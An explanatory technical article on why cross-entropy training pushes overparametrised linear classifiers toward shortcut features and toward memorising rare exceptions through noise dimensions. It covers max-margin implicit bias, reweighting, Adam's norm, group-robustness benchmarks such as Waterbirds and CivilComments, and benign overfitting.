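# How cross-entropy training makes overparametrised models rely on shortcuts and memorise noise

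## How a model can fit a shortcut and memorise the exceptions

Researchers train a classifier by adjusting its parameters until its outputs agree with the labels on a set of examples. A common failure is shortcut learning, in which the classifier relies on a feature that predicts the label for most training examples but whose link to the label can change in new data. In the standard example, most photographs of cows show them on grass and most photographs of camels show them on sand, so a classifier can label most of the photographs correctly from the background alone.

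*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) showed that recognition systems classify cows correctly on alpine pastures but miss or misclassify them on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) turned this finding into a thought experiment about a network that labels green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

Suppose a training set has 100 photographs of cows and camels, 90 with the animal's usual background and 10 without (a cow on a beach, a camel in a meadow). A rule that uses only the background gets those 10 wrong, yet large networks routinely finish training with no errors. A network can do this by recognising the animal itself, or by keeping the background rule for the 90 and fitting each of the 10 through incidental details of that picture, such as a fence post in a corner or the exact pattern of grain. In the second case, the model has memorised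 the exceptions. It has the same training error as a model that recognises the animal, but it will call the next cow on a beach a camel, because the new picture lacks the memorised details and the model falls back on the background rule.

### The example as a linear model

Most of the exact results on this failure concern linear models, and the cow and camel case fits into one easily. Let the label y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, and let each photograph consist of three parts:

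- The **stable feature** is the animal itself. Its link to the label holds in training and afterwards. In the simplest case its value is just y.
- The **shortcut feature** is the background, z, which is +1 for grass and −1 for sand. It enters the input multiplied by a scale B.
- The **noise features** are d further numbers, written δ, which are random, differ from one photograph to the next and carry no information about the label.

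A linear classifier multiplies every input number by a weight, adds up the results and reads the label off the sign of the sum:

f(x) = w_y·y + w_z·B·z + w_e·δ

Here w_y and w_z are single weights, and w_e is a list of d weights, one for each noise feature. The set-up and symbols come from *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), except that here d counts only the noise dimensions.

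The scale B matters because a feature with large values needs only a small weight to have a given effect. Backgrounds plausibly have this advantage, since they fill more of the picture than the animal does. A test problem in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) gives the animal features one hundredth of the scale of the background features, so a classifier that uses only the animal needs large weights. The weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights, is the usual measure of their overall size.

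The **margin** of an example is its label times the model's output, y·f(x). A positive margin means the prediction is correct, and a larger one means it is more confident. One classifier uses only the animal, with w_y = 1 and every other weight at zero. A second classifier ignores the animal and uses the background and the noise. It sets w_z = 1/B, so the background contributes +1 to the margin of each of the 90 ordinary photographs and −1 to the margin of each of the 10 exceptions. It sets the noise weights so that they add 2 to the margin of each exception and almost nothing to the margins of the other photographs. Such noise weights exist when d is large enough compared with the number of exceptions.

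| Photograph | Margin, animal only | Margin, background plus memorised exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Training, usual background | 1 | about 1 |
| Training, exception | 1 | −1 + 2 = 1 |
| New, usual background | 1 | about 1 |
| New, exception | 1 | about −1 |

The two columns differ only in the last row, which no training example can reveal.

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for training classifiers, does not distinguish between the two classifiers either. With two classes, the loss on an example is log(1 + exp(−margin)), which is 1.31 at a margin of −1, 0.69 at 0 and 0.31 at 1. Both classifiers have a margin of 1 on every training photograph, so their loss on each is about 0.31. If all the weights grow tenfold, the margins become 10 and the loss falls to about 0.00005 for both. Data are **linearly separable** if some linear classifier gives every example a positive margin. Scaling up the weights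 of any such classifier brings its loss as close to zero as one likes.

So something other than the loss value must determine which classifier training produces. For linear models, this is the weight norm. Gradient descent on cross-entropy turns the weights toward the maximum-margin classifier, which has the smallest norm among those that give every training example a margin of at least 1. We can therefore compare relying on the animal with relying on the background by the norm each requires, where memorising the exceptions increases the norm.

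A model is **overparametrised** when it has more parameters than it needs to fit every training example, which for a linear model means more dimensions than examples. With that many dimensions and random noise features, a linear model can fit any labels, so a perfect training score doesn't show which features it uses. Memorising a small number of exceptions takes fewer dimensions. The main simulation by Puli and colleagues has 1,000 training examples and only 300 dimensions.

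*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) simulates the cow and camel case with and without noise features. The background agreed with the label in 90% of training examples and had five times the scale of the animal. Without noise features, the model first learned the background and got the majority right. The exceptions still had a high loss, so it then shifted its weight to the animal until it did well on new exceptions too. With noise features, the model also learned the background first, but it then used the noise to fit the exceptions, never shifted to the animal, and did poorly on new exceptions. The shift never came because the gradient of cross-entropy on an example shrinks toward zero as its margin grows, so once every example has a large margin, the weights barely change. The problem is deliberately simple, but the simulation isolates the effect of the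 noise features because the shortcut was the same in both runs.

### Groups and benchmarks

Average accuracy hides this failure, because a model that gets every new exception wrong can still score 90% if exceptions are as rare in the test set as among the 100 photographs. Researchers therefore divide examples into groups. In Puli and colleagues' terms, the **shortcut group** contains the examples that the best classifier using only the shortcut gets right, and the **leftover group** contains the rest. Other papers use the terms majority and minority groups. Of n training examples, k are in the leftover group; in the illustration, n = 100 and k = 10. Experimenters usually divide examples more finely, by every combination of label and shortcut value, and report **worst-group accuracy**, the test accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

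Three benchmarks recur in this work.

*Waterbirds* is a dataset built to reproduce the cow and camel problem. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of existing photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The label is waterbird (such as gulls, pelicans and mallards) or landbird. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

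The second benchmark uses *CelebA*, a collection of celebrity portraits. The label is whether the person has blond hair, and the shortcut is gender, since very few of the men are blond.

*CivilComments* is a large set of online comments, labelled by whether raters found them toxic. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) released the comments, in which crowd workers had also marked references to identity groups, and the benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020) adapted the dataset. The shortcut is the mention of any of eight identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, Black and White. A classifier that relies on this shortcut will flag harmless comments merely because they mention one of these groups.

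| Benchmark | Label | Shortcut | Training examples | Groups | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | waterbird or landbird | water or land background | 4,795 | 4 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | blond or not | gender | 162,770 | 4 | 1,387 blond men |
| CivilComments | toxic or not | mention of an identity | 269,038 | 4, or 16 overlapping | 12,731 toxic comments with no identity mentioned (four-group version) |

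One version of CivilComments has 16 overlapping groups, one for each combination of eight identities and two labels, and the other merges the identities into a single yes-or-no feature. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) point out in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* that worst-group figures from the two versions are not comparable. *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026) still uses these benchmarks and reports its lowest accuracies on waterbirds on land and on non-toxic comments that mention Black identity.

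Waterbirds matches the cow and camel example more closely than CelebA and CivilComments do, according to the group counts that LaBonte and colleagues give. In Waterbirds, 98% of images with a land background show a landbird and 85% of those with a water background show a waterbird, so the background rule fails on only 240 training images, 5% of the total. In CelebA, 98% of the men are not blond, but neither are 76% of the women. The best guess from gender alone is therefore "not blond" for everybody, and on a strict reading the leftover group is all 24,267 blond people, women included. Similarly, most comments in CivilComments are non-toxic whether or not they mention an identity. On these two datasets, the shortcut changes how likely each label is but not which label is more likely, and it would change that only if the two labels were balanced first. Results that assume a clean split into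 shortcut and leftover groups therefore apply most directly to Waterbirds.

These datasets are relevant to memorisation because a model can fit every group in training and still do much worse on some of them at test time. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard network to 100% accuracy on every training group, but at test time it got only 60% of the worst group right, against 97% on average.

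### Why a perfect stable feature makes this puzzling

In some cases, a model learns a shortcut because the shortcut predicts the label better than the intended feature does. Suppose the photographs are so blurred that the shape of the animal indicates the right label only 80% of the time, while the background does so 90% of the time, and suppose the two err independently. When they disagree, the background is right in 69% of cases. The best possible classifier for such data therefore follows the background, and it gets 90% right, compared with 80% for the animal alone. Any training method that aims at accurate predictions on data like the training set should produce a classifier that does the same. This becomes harmful later, when the classifier is given photographs of cows on beaches. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and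 colleagues, 2020) bases its theory on a case of this kind, in which the stable feature is noisier than the shortcut.

The explanation fails when the photographs are sharp. If the animal determines the label without error, it is a **perfect stable feature**, and once the animal is known, the background adds no information about the label. The best predictor for the training distribution therefore ignores the shortcut, so it is still the best predictor when the backgrounds change. Puli and colleagues count Waterbirds and CelebA among such tasks, since the bird's body determines the label in Waterbirds and hair colour determines it in CelebA. Yet trained models still use the shortcut. In a linear simulation by Puli and colleagues, where the stable feature is exactly y, the model fitted all the training examples but scored below 40%, worse than random guessing, on test data in which the shortcut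 usually indicated the wrong label.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, sharpen the puzzle with an example that has only the animal and the background, and no noise features. There are then four kinds of photograph and two conditions for a margin of at least 1:

- w_y + B·w_z ≥ 1 on the usual backgrounds,
- w_y − B·w_z ≥ 1 on the exceptions.

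Adding them gives w_y ≥ 1, so the solution with the smallest norm is w_y = 1 and w_z = 0. As long as there is at least one exception, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background, however large B is and however rare the exceptions are. Neither the correlation nor the scale of the shortcut is enough to make this classifier fail. A preference for simple features, another popular explanation, does not account for reliance on the shortcut either, because both features here are equally simple and the shortcut is less accurate.

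It is debatable how far real tasks are perfect in this sense. A bird's body may determine the label in principle, but a network trained on a few thousand images may extract it only imperfectly, so the stable feature that reaches the last layer is noisy. CivilComments fits the description worst, because its labels record raters' judgements, and raters can disagree about the same words.

### Two meanings of "fitting noise"

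In machine learning, "fitting noise" often means fitting wrong labels. If someone has labelled a camel as a cow, a model with zero training error has to output "cow" for that camel, which it can't do by recognising the animal correctly.

The exceptions in the cow and camel case are different because their labels are correct. The stable feature would fit the cow on the beach, but the model fits it through irrelevant input dimensions instead, so the noise is in the input. This second meaning of noise is the one that matters for shortcuts.

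The two can occur together. Bayat and colleagues separated them in a small regression task with one true feature, random errors in the targets and a set of noise inputs whose strength they varied. They trained every model until it fitted the data almost exactly. With weak noise inputs, the model learned the true function and used the noise inputs only to fit the errors in the targets, which did little harm on new data. With noise inputs ten times stronger, it learned the true function only in part and relied on the noise inputs for the rest. With no noise inputs, the function it learned had to pass through every faulty target, so it predicted badly between them. Memorising through noise inputs can therefore be fairly harmless when it fits errors that no good feature could explain, but it does damage when it replaces a good feature.

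Waterbirds contains both kinds of noise. Some of its labels are known to be wrong, and each of its 56 waterbirds on land has its own incidental pixels. Some recent work, including *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), also tests on a version with corrected labels. Correcting the labels removes the first kind of noise, but the waterbirds on land are still as rare as before and keep their incidental pixels.

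## Why cross-entropy leads linear models to the maximum margin

Gradient descent trains a model by repeatedly moving its weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved that on linearly separable data these steps turn the weights toward the maximum-margin classifier, although neither the margin nor the weight norm appears in the loss. Researchers call such a tendency an implicit bias of the optimiser.

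The theorem covers most overparametrised linear models, because random data with far more dimensions than examples are separable with high probability, as *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (2021) points out.

### The loss has no minimum

Let x_i be the list of all the input numbers of example i (animal, background and noise) and w the list of all the weights, so that the model's output is w·x_i and the margin is m_i = y_i(w·x_i). The total loss is

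L(w) = Σ log(1 + exp(−m_i)).

A smooth function can have a minimum only where its gradient is zero. Since the data are separable, some set of weights w* gives every example a positive margin, m_i*. The slope of the loss in the direction of w* is

−Σ m_i* / (1 + exp(m_i)).

Every term in the sum is positive, so the slope is negative at every finite w. Moving further along w* always lowers the loss, so no finite w minimises it.

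Gradient descent with a small enough step nevertheless drives the gradient to zero. The slope above can approach zero only if every exp(m_i) goes to infinity, so all the margins and the norm of w grow without limit, and the loss tends to zero. But the classifier's predictions depend only on the direction of w, which can converge while the norm keeps growing.

### The smallest margins decide the direction

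One step of gradient descent with step size η adds this to the weights:

η Σ y_i x_i / (1 + exp(m_i)).

Each example moves the weights in the direction of its input times its label, with a strength of 1/(1 + exp(m_i)), where m_i is the example's margin. For large margins, this strength is almost exactly exp(−m_i).

Suppose the direction of the weight vector has nearly settled and only the overall scale g still grows. An example with margin g then has about exp(0.5g) times as much weight in the gradient as one with margin 1.5g. That factor is about 150 when g = 10 and about 22,000 when g = 20. As g grows, the gradient comes almost entirely from the examples tied for the smallest margin, which are called **support vectors**. The norm of the weight vector goes to infinity, so the contribution of the early steps becomes negligible, and the limiting direction is a sum of support vectors with non-negative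 coefficients.

Let ŵ be a set of weights in this direction, scaled so that the smallest margin is 1. Then

ŵ = Σ α_i y_i x_i, where α_i ≥ 0, and α_i = 0 for every example with a margin above 1.

These happen to be the optimality conditions (the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions) for the following problem:

minimise ‖w‖² subject to y_i(w·x_i) ≥ 1 for every i.

The problem is convex and has a single solution, so weights that meet the constraints and the conditions must be that solution. The solution is the maximum-margin classifier in its minimum-norm form. If a classifier has norm 1 and smallest margin γ, dividing its weights by γ gives a smallest margin of 1 and a norm of 1/γ, so maximising γ is equivalent to minimising the norm.

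The sketch assumes that the direction settles, which the full proof has to establish. Soudry and colleagues showed that after t steps

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and grows no faster than log log t in the exceptional ones. The starting point doesn't matter, nor does the step size as long as it is below a threshold that depends on the data. They proved a similar result for cross-entropy with more than two classes, where each class has its own weights and the score of the right class must beat every other score by at least 1.

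Applied to the cow and camel model, the sum over support vectors separates into three parts. Let A_s be the total of the α_i in the shortcut group and A_l the total in the leftover group. Then

- w_y = A_s + A_l,
- w_z = B(A_s − A_l),
- w_e = Σ α_i y_i δ_i.

The background gets a positive weight exactly when the shortcut group has the larger total. The noise weights are a weighted sum of the noise in the training photographs, which makes memorisation possible.

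### How slowly the direction settles

The logarithm in the theorem comes from the shrinking gradient. When the support vectors have margin g, each step increases g by an amount proportional to exp(−g). Setting g = log t gives this growth rate, since log(t + 1) − log t is about 1/t, which equals exp(−log t). The loss falls as 1/t.

The direction converges much more slowly. The main term grows as log t while the remainder stays about the same size, so the distance between the normalised weights and their limit shrinks only as 1/log t. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, from a thousand to a million, then to a trillion. Soudry and colleagues constructed an example showing that this rate is tight. They also cite follow-up work showing that normalising the gradient, which stops the steps from shrinking with the loss, gives a much faster rate of log(t)/√t for the exponential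 loss.

"The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data" also reports slow growth of the weights in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Between 50 and 4,000 passes through the training data, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, while the norm of the last layer only about doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. The error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The theory for linear models predicts that loss can rise while error falls. If ŵ misclassifies a new example, its margin becomes more negative in proportion to log t, so longer training makes the model more confident in the mistake. For example, if ŵ classifies a cow on a beach as a camel, the model becomes more confident that it is a camel.

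Practical training stops long before log t is large, so early behaviour matters. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, measured alignment by the cosine of the angle between the current weights and the maximum-margin direction, which is 1 when they point the same way. Even from a bad starting point, the weights soon come within 90 degrees of that direction. The cosine then rises roughly in proportion to log log t. Bao also proved a matching upper bound, so this early growth can't be much faster with small step sizes. Most of the gain comes early, because log log t rises as much between steps 10 and 1,000 as between steps 1,000 and one billion.

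However, the guarantee only covers modest alignment. If every input has a norm of at most 1 and the best achievable margin at weight norm 1 is γ, it covers a cosine of up to about γ, or about √γ for favourable datasets. With γ = 0.1, even the larger cosine is only about 0.32, an angle of about 72 degrees. The weights quickly became better aligned than this in Bao's simulations, but Bao leaves proving this as an open problem. Training therefore reliably heads towards the maximum-margin classifier, but there is no general guarantee that a model is close to it after an ordinary number of steps.

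### Why fixed weights on the examples do not change the limit

On separable data, multiplying the loss on rare exceptions by a constant to make up for their rarity does not change the maximum-margin direction that a linear model's weights converge to. With 90 ordinary photographs and 10 exceptions, for example, a factor of 9 gives both groups equal total weight, but the weights still converge to the same direction.

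Consider the pull of one example. If its loss has weight c_i, its strength for large margins is

c_i exp(−m_i) = exp(−(m_i − log c_i)).

A weight of 9 therefore has the same effect as lowering the example's margin by log 9, about 2.2. This shift matters while margins are around 2 but becomes negligible as they grow without limit. The support-vector conditions do not change either, because they require only non-negative coefficients, and multiplying these by positive weights keeps them non-negative. So fixed weights change the remainder ρ(t) but not ŵ.

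Rosset, Zhu and Hastie give a short proof in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* for a slightly different procedure, which minimises the loss plus a penalty λ‖w‖² and then lets λ shrink to zero. As λ shrinks, the norm of the solution goes to infinity, so we need to find which direction has the lowest loss at a very large norm. Take two classifiers of norm 1 that separate the data, with smallest margins M and m, where M is larger. Multiply the weights of both by t. The larger-margin classifier has a loss of at most n·ℓ(tM), because each of the n examples has a margin of at least tM. The other has a loss of at least ℓ(tm), because one of its examples has a margin of tm. For cross-entropy, the ratio of ℓ(tm) to ℓ(tM) is about exp(t(M − m)), so once t is large enough for this ratio to exceed n, the larger-margin classifier has the lower loss.

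If the examples are weighted, the first bound becomes the total weight times ℓ(tM) and the second becomes the smallest weight times ℓ(tm). The exponential must then exceed the total weight divided by the smallest weight, instead of n. In the example, this raises the threshold from 100 to 180. If the two margins differ by 0.1, the classifier with the larger margin is guaranteed to have the lower loss once t passes about 52, rather than about 46.

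Sagawa and colleagues rely on this equivalence in their theory, using one analysis of the maximum-margin classifier for both reweighted and ordinary training. The equivalence requires separable data, because otherwise the loss can have a finite minimum, which reweighting will generally move. The weights must also be positive, because a weight of zero deletes the example and its constraint, which can change the resulting classifier. The result applies only in the limit, so reweighting may still affect a model whose training stops early or keeps a substantial penalty on the norm.

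### Which losses share this limit

The argument works because exp(−m) falls so fast that, once margins are large, a slightly smaller margin makes the loss many times larger. Rosset and colleagues formalise this by requiring the ratio ℓ((1 − ε)m)/ℓ(m) to go to infinity as m grows, for every ε between 0 and 1. Cross-entropy and the exponential loss exp(−m) both satisfy this condition. The hinge loss of support vector machines, max(0, 1 − m), satisfies a version of it because it reaches zero at a margin of 1. Soudry and colleagues' theorem for gradient descent assumes a loss whose slope has an exponential tail, as cross-entropy's does. The shape of the loss at small or negative margins doesn't affect the limit.

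Losses with polynomial tails need not lead to the maximum margin. If the loss behaves like 1/m at large margins m, an example's influence on the gradient shrinks like 1/m². An example with 1.5 times the margin of another therefore has 1/2.25 times the influence, however large the margins grow, so the easier example never becomes negligible. Multiplying an example's loss by a fixed weight also continues to have an effect.

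Unlike cross-entropy, the squared loss, (1 − m)², has finite minima and penalises margins above 1. In an overparametrised linear model, gradient descent on the squared loss from zero weights converges to the smallest weights that give every example a margin of exactly 1. The maximum-margin solution is the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1, so the two solutions generally differ. They coincide when every example is a support vector. *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime* (Chatterji and Long, 2021) cites a result that this happens for Gaussian inputs when there are enough dimensions. In very high dimensions, the choice between squared loss and cross-entropy can therefore matter less than the formulas suggest.

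### How the optimiser changes the norm

The results so far use the Euclidean norm of the weights, which is specific to gradient descent. Soudry and colleagues found in experiments that adding momentum, or computing each step from a random part of the data, did not change the limit. But Adam, the standard optimiser for large networks, had not reached the Euclidean maximum-margin classifier after two million passes through a small dataset.

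Adam divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's recent gradients, so every weight moves by a similar amount, whether its gradient is large or small. As a result, on separable data Adam tends toward the classifier with the largest margin relative to the maximum norm, which is the largest absolute value of any weight. A weight of 0.1 on each of 300 noise features has a Euclidean norm of 1.7 but a maximum norm of only 0.1. Comparisons of shortcut and stable features that use the Euclidean norm therefore need to be recalculated for Adam.

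Which norm applies to Adam depends partly on ε, a tiny constant in the denominator that prevents division by zero and is 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch. As the gradients shrink toward zero, ε dominates the denominator, and Adam turns into ordinary gradient descent with momentum. Proofs therefore give the Euclidean norm if they keep ε positive and the maximum norm if they set it to zero.

Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, worked out how long the change from the maximum norm to the Euclidean norm takes for small ε. With step sizes that decay as 1/√t, the updates start to resemble gradient descent after on the order of (log(1/ε))² steps. The classifier's direction changes much later, after a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε, because the weights are already large when the updates change and small steps barely affect their direction.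 In experiments with 64 examples in 128 dimensions, at ε = 10⁻¹¹, 83% of the gap in Euclidean margin remained after the updates had become almost proportional to the gradient. The maximum norm therefore seems to be the better approximation for training runs of ordinary length, even though the Euclidean norm is the correct limit.

The learning-rate schedule and the batch size matter too. In *Watch Your Step*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) show that Adam with ε set to zero leads linear models to the maximum-norm classifier when the learning rate decays. For a constant rate, they prove this only if the direction of the gradient converges and no coordinate vanishes in the limit. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) construct datasets on which Adam converges to the Euclidean maximum-margin classifier when it uses one example per step. They also prove that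 Signum, a simpler method that uses only the sign of the averaged gradient, reaches the maximum-norm classifier with any batch size.

### The maximum margin alone does not favour the shortcut

In the example from Nagarajan and colleagues with no noise features, the maximum-margin classifier ignores the background. To see what keeps the background out, let a = w_y be the animal's contribution to the margin and s = B·w_z the background's contribution on ordinary photographs. The problem is to minimise

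a² + s²/B² subject to a + s ≥ 1 and a − s ≥ 1.

The first constraint comes from the ordinary photographs and the second from the exceptions. Together they force a ≥ 1, so the solution is a = 1 and s = 0. A larger B lets the model use the background with a smaller weight, but any positive s still requires a to be above 1 to satisfy the second constraint.

Without the exceptions, only the constraint a + s ≥ 1 remains, and the solution is a = 1/(1 + B²) and s = B²/(1 + B²). With B = 5, the background supplies 96% of the margin, the weight norm is 0.2, and a new cow on a beach gets a margin of −0.92. Adding a single exception to the training set raises the smallest possible norm to 1 and removes the background from the classifier completely.

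The support-vector coefficients explain why the rarity of the exceptions makes no difference. Since w_z = B(A_s − A_l) is zero and w_y = A_s + A_l is 1, the coefficients in each group sum to one half. With 90 ordinary photographs and 10 exceptions, the average exception therefore has nine times the coefficient of the average ordinary photograph. Gradient descent produces this ratio without reweighting, because the exceptions keep slightly smaller margins and so have larger gradients. This adjustment is slow, so if training stops early, the model still has some weight on the background.

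Changing the optimiser doesn't make the model use the shortcut here either. Under the maximum norm, the constraints still require w_y to be at least 1, and when w_y = 1 they still require w_z to be zero.

In the cow and camel model, the maximum-margin classifier can use the background only if something other than the animal helps to fit the exceptions. If other features add h to the margin of each exception without changing the margins of the ordinary photographs, the second constraint becomes a − s + h ≥ 1. Setting h = 2 then allows a = 0 and s = 1, as in the earlier classifier that memorises the exceptions. At B = 5, this classifier needs a background weight of only 0.2, whereas the animal needed a weight of 1. Only the noise features can provide h, so whether the maximum-margin classifier uses the background depends on how much weight norm this takes.

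## How noise features let a linear model memorise single examples

In the cow and camel model, the linear classifier can use the background only if the noise features add about 2 to the margin of each exception. The weight norm needed to do this depends on the geometry of random vectors in many dimensions.

### The price of one example

Let each of the d noise features be an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The squared length of photograph i's noise vector, ‖δ_i‖², is a sum of d squared draws, so it averages d and typically differs from d by about √(2d). The inner product of two photographs' noise vectors, δ_i·δ_j, is a sum of d products that are negative as often as positive, so it averages zero and is typically about √d in size. The cosine of the angle between the two vectors is therefore typically about 1/√d in size. With d = 10,000 that is 0.01,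 and the angle is usually within a degree or so of 90°.

Now add (m·y_i/d)·δ_i to the noise weights w_e. This has three effects:

- The margin of photograph i rises by m‖δ_i‖²/d, which is about m.
- The margin of any other photograph changes by about m/√d, in a random direction.
- The added piece has a squared norm of m²‖δ_i‖²/d², which is about m²/d.

With m = 2 and d = 10,000, the exception's margin rises by 2, every other photograph's margin changes by about 0.02, and the squared norm of the noise weights is 0.0004. Each weight is tiny, but on photograph i all 10,000 contributions have the same sign, while on other photographs they mostly cancel. No noise weights with a smaller squared norm could raise the margin by m, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality implies that the squared norm must be at least m²/‖δ_i‖².

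If the noise features have variance σ² instead of 1, the squared weight norm needed to memorise one example with margin m becomes m²/(σ²d). Stronger noise therefore lets the model memorise an example with smaller weights, although the angles between the noise vectors stay the same.

### The price of k examples

To memorise all k exceptions, add up the pieces:

w_e = (m/d) Σ y_i δ_i, summed over the leftover group.

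Each coordinate of the sum has variance k, so the sum's squared length is about kd, and the squared norm of w_e is about m²k/d. This squared norm grows in proportion to k, the number of memorised examples.

The interference grows more slowly. The noise of the exceptions adds k small random contributions to every photograph, with a typical combined size of m√(k/d). The largest interference among n photographs is roughly √(2 log n) times that, so interference is negligible for every photograph only when d is much larger than k log n. The theorem of Bayat and colleagues on shortcuts and memorisation assumes that d is much larger than log n. This makes any two noise vectors nearly orthogonal, but does not by itself make the combined interference of many memorised examples small.

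A model can also cancel the interference exactly, by choosing the smallest w_e that adds m to each exception and nothing to the other n − k training photographs. For Gaussian noise, the average squared norm of this solution is m²k/(d − n − 1), provided d exceeds n + 1. For 100 photographs, 10 exceptions and m = 2, the figures are:

| d | Cost, m²k/d | Typical interference, m√(k/d) | Cost with exact cancellation |
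|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.133 | 0.37 | 0.201 |
| 1,000 | 0.040 | 0.20 | 0.044 |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 0.004 |

When there are more examples than dimensions, exact cancellation is generally impossible. But the maximum-margin problem only requires margins of at least 1, so a model can still memorise a few examples if the margins of the others are far enough above 1.

The noise in a new photograph is independent of the noise in the training set, so w_e randomly raises or lowers the photograph's margin by only about m√(k/d). At d = 10,000, a new photograph of a cow on a beach still has a margin of about −1 ± 0.06.

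Real noise rarely has its variance spread this evenly across directions. In general, the typical cosine between two noise vectors is the Frobenius norm of the noise covariance matrix (the root of the sum of its squared entries) divided by its trace. If one direction carries half of the total variance, the cosine is around one half however many dimensions there are. Memorising single examples easily and precisely therefore requires variance in many directions, which a high-dimensional input alone does not guarantee.

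### A formal definition

The maximum-margin classifier's noise weights have the form w_e = Σ α_i y_i δ_i, so the size of α_i measures how much the model uses example i's own noise to fit it. Sagawa and colleagues therefore define a model as memorising example i if |α_i| is at least τ/σ²_noise, where σ²_noise is the total variance of the noise features and τ is a chosen threshold (they write it as γ²). For d features of variance 1, the condition becomes |α_i| ≥ τ/d, which means the example's own noise shifts its output by at least about τ. Their proof uses τ = 0.9, so the exceptions above, with α_i = 2/d, count as memorised.

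Their noise is scaled differently. Each of the N noise features has variance σ²_noise/N, so the squared length of a noise vector stays near σ²_noise however large N is. Adding features therefore makes the noise vectors more nearly orthogonal without reducing the weight norm needed to memorise an example. With features of variance 1, adding more also reduces that norm. In their setup, the squared norm m²/d becomes m²/σ²_noise, and the cosine 1/√d becomes 1/√N. Their theorem allows N to grow while σ²_noise stays small compared with the number of examples, so memorising still requires a large weight norm.

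The definition is useful because the norm and the number of memorised examples bound each other. Sagawa and colleagues construct a classifier that memorises only the leftover group and has a squared norm of at most about 1.7 + 6.8k/σ²_noise. The 1.7 comes from the shortcut weight, and the factor is 6.8 instead of 4 because their shortcut is slightly noisy and their bound is somewhat loose. Conversely, a classifier that memorises q majority examples needs a squared norm of at least about 0.8q/σ²_noise, so a classifier with a small norm cannot memorise many of them.

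The proof requires every inner product between noise vectors to be below σ²_noise/n⁶, which makes interference negligible. That takes more than n¹² noise features, which no real model has. The interference formula suggests that the same result holds with far fewer noise features.

### When memorising is harmless

Leave out the background for a moment and let the animal have strength μ, so that the stable feature's value is μy. Suppose the animal contributes t to every training margin and the photograph's own noise contributes the remaining 1 − t. Ignoring interference, the squared norm is

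t²/μ² + (1 − t)²·n/d,

which is smallest at t = μ²n/(d + μ²n).

On a new photograph, the animal still contributes t, and the noise weights add a random number of typical size (1 − t)√(n/d). The ratio of the first to the second, μ²√(n/d), determines the error rate.

With 100 photographs, d = 10,000 and μ = 1, the animal supplies only 1% of each training margin. The ratio is 0.1, and the classifier gets 46% of new photographs wrong. It fails even without a shortcut, because memorising every photograph takes smaller weights than using the animal. With μ = 10, memorised noise still supplies half of each training margin, but the ratio is 10 and the classifier makes almost no errors on new photographs. This is because the animal's signal points in the same direction in every photograph, so its contributions to the weights add up, whereas the noise vectors point in different directions.

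The same calculation works when some labels are wrong. If 10% of the labels are flipped and μ = 10, then t is 0.4, so the noise supplies 0.6 of the margin on correctly labelled photographs and 1.4 on mislabelled ones. The model fits every wrong label, yet on new photographs the animal's contribution is still 5.5 times the typical size of the noise. Researchers call it **benign overfitting** when a model fits all its training labels, including the wrong ones, and still predicts about as well as possible.

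### What the theorems require

Chatterji and Long proved the founding result for maximum-margin classifiers with noisy labels. In their model, inputs cluster around μ for one class and −μ for the other, with roughly independent noise in d dimensions. The error on new examples is at most

η + exp(−c‖μ‖⁴/d),

where η is the fraction of wrong labels and c is a constant. An adversary may choose which labels are wrong, but η must be below a small constant. The dimension must exceed a constant times both ‖μ‖²n and n² log n. Under these conditions, the losses of any two training examples stay within a constant factor of each other, which prevents mislabelled examples from dominating the classifier.

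The bound gets worse if the number of irrelevant features grows while the signal stays fixed. Chatterji and Long ran a simulation with 100 training examples and 100 weakly informative features. As they added irrelevant features, test error first fell and then rose.

Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, showed that the key condition is that the noise vectors are nearly orthogonal. Their lengths need not be similar, and their entries need only slightly more than a finite variance. The paper assumes that each label flips at random with a fixed probability below one half. For well-spread noise and d far above n² (somewhat more if the lengths vary a lot), it proves that overfitting is benign if and only if ‖μ‖ is much larger than (d/n)^(1/4), which is equivalent to the ratio μ²√(n/d) being large.

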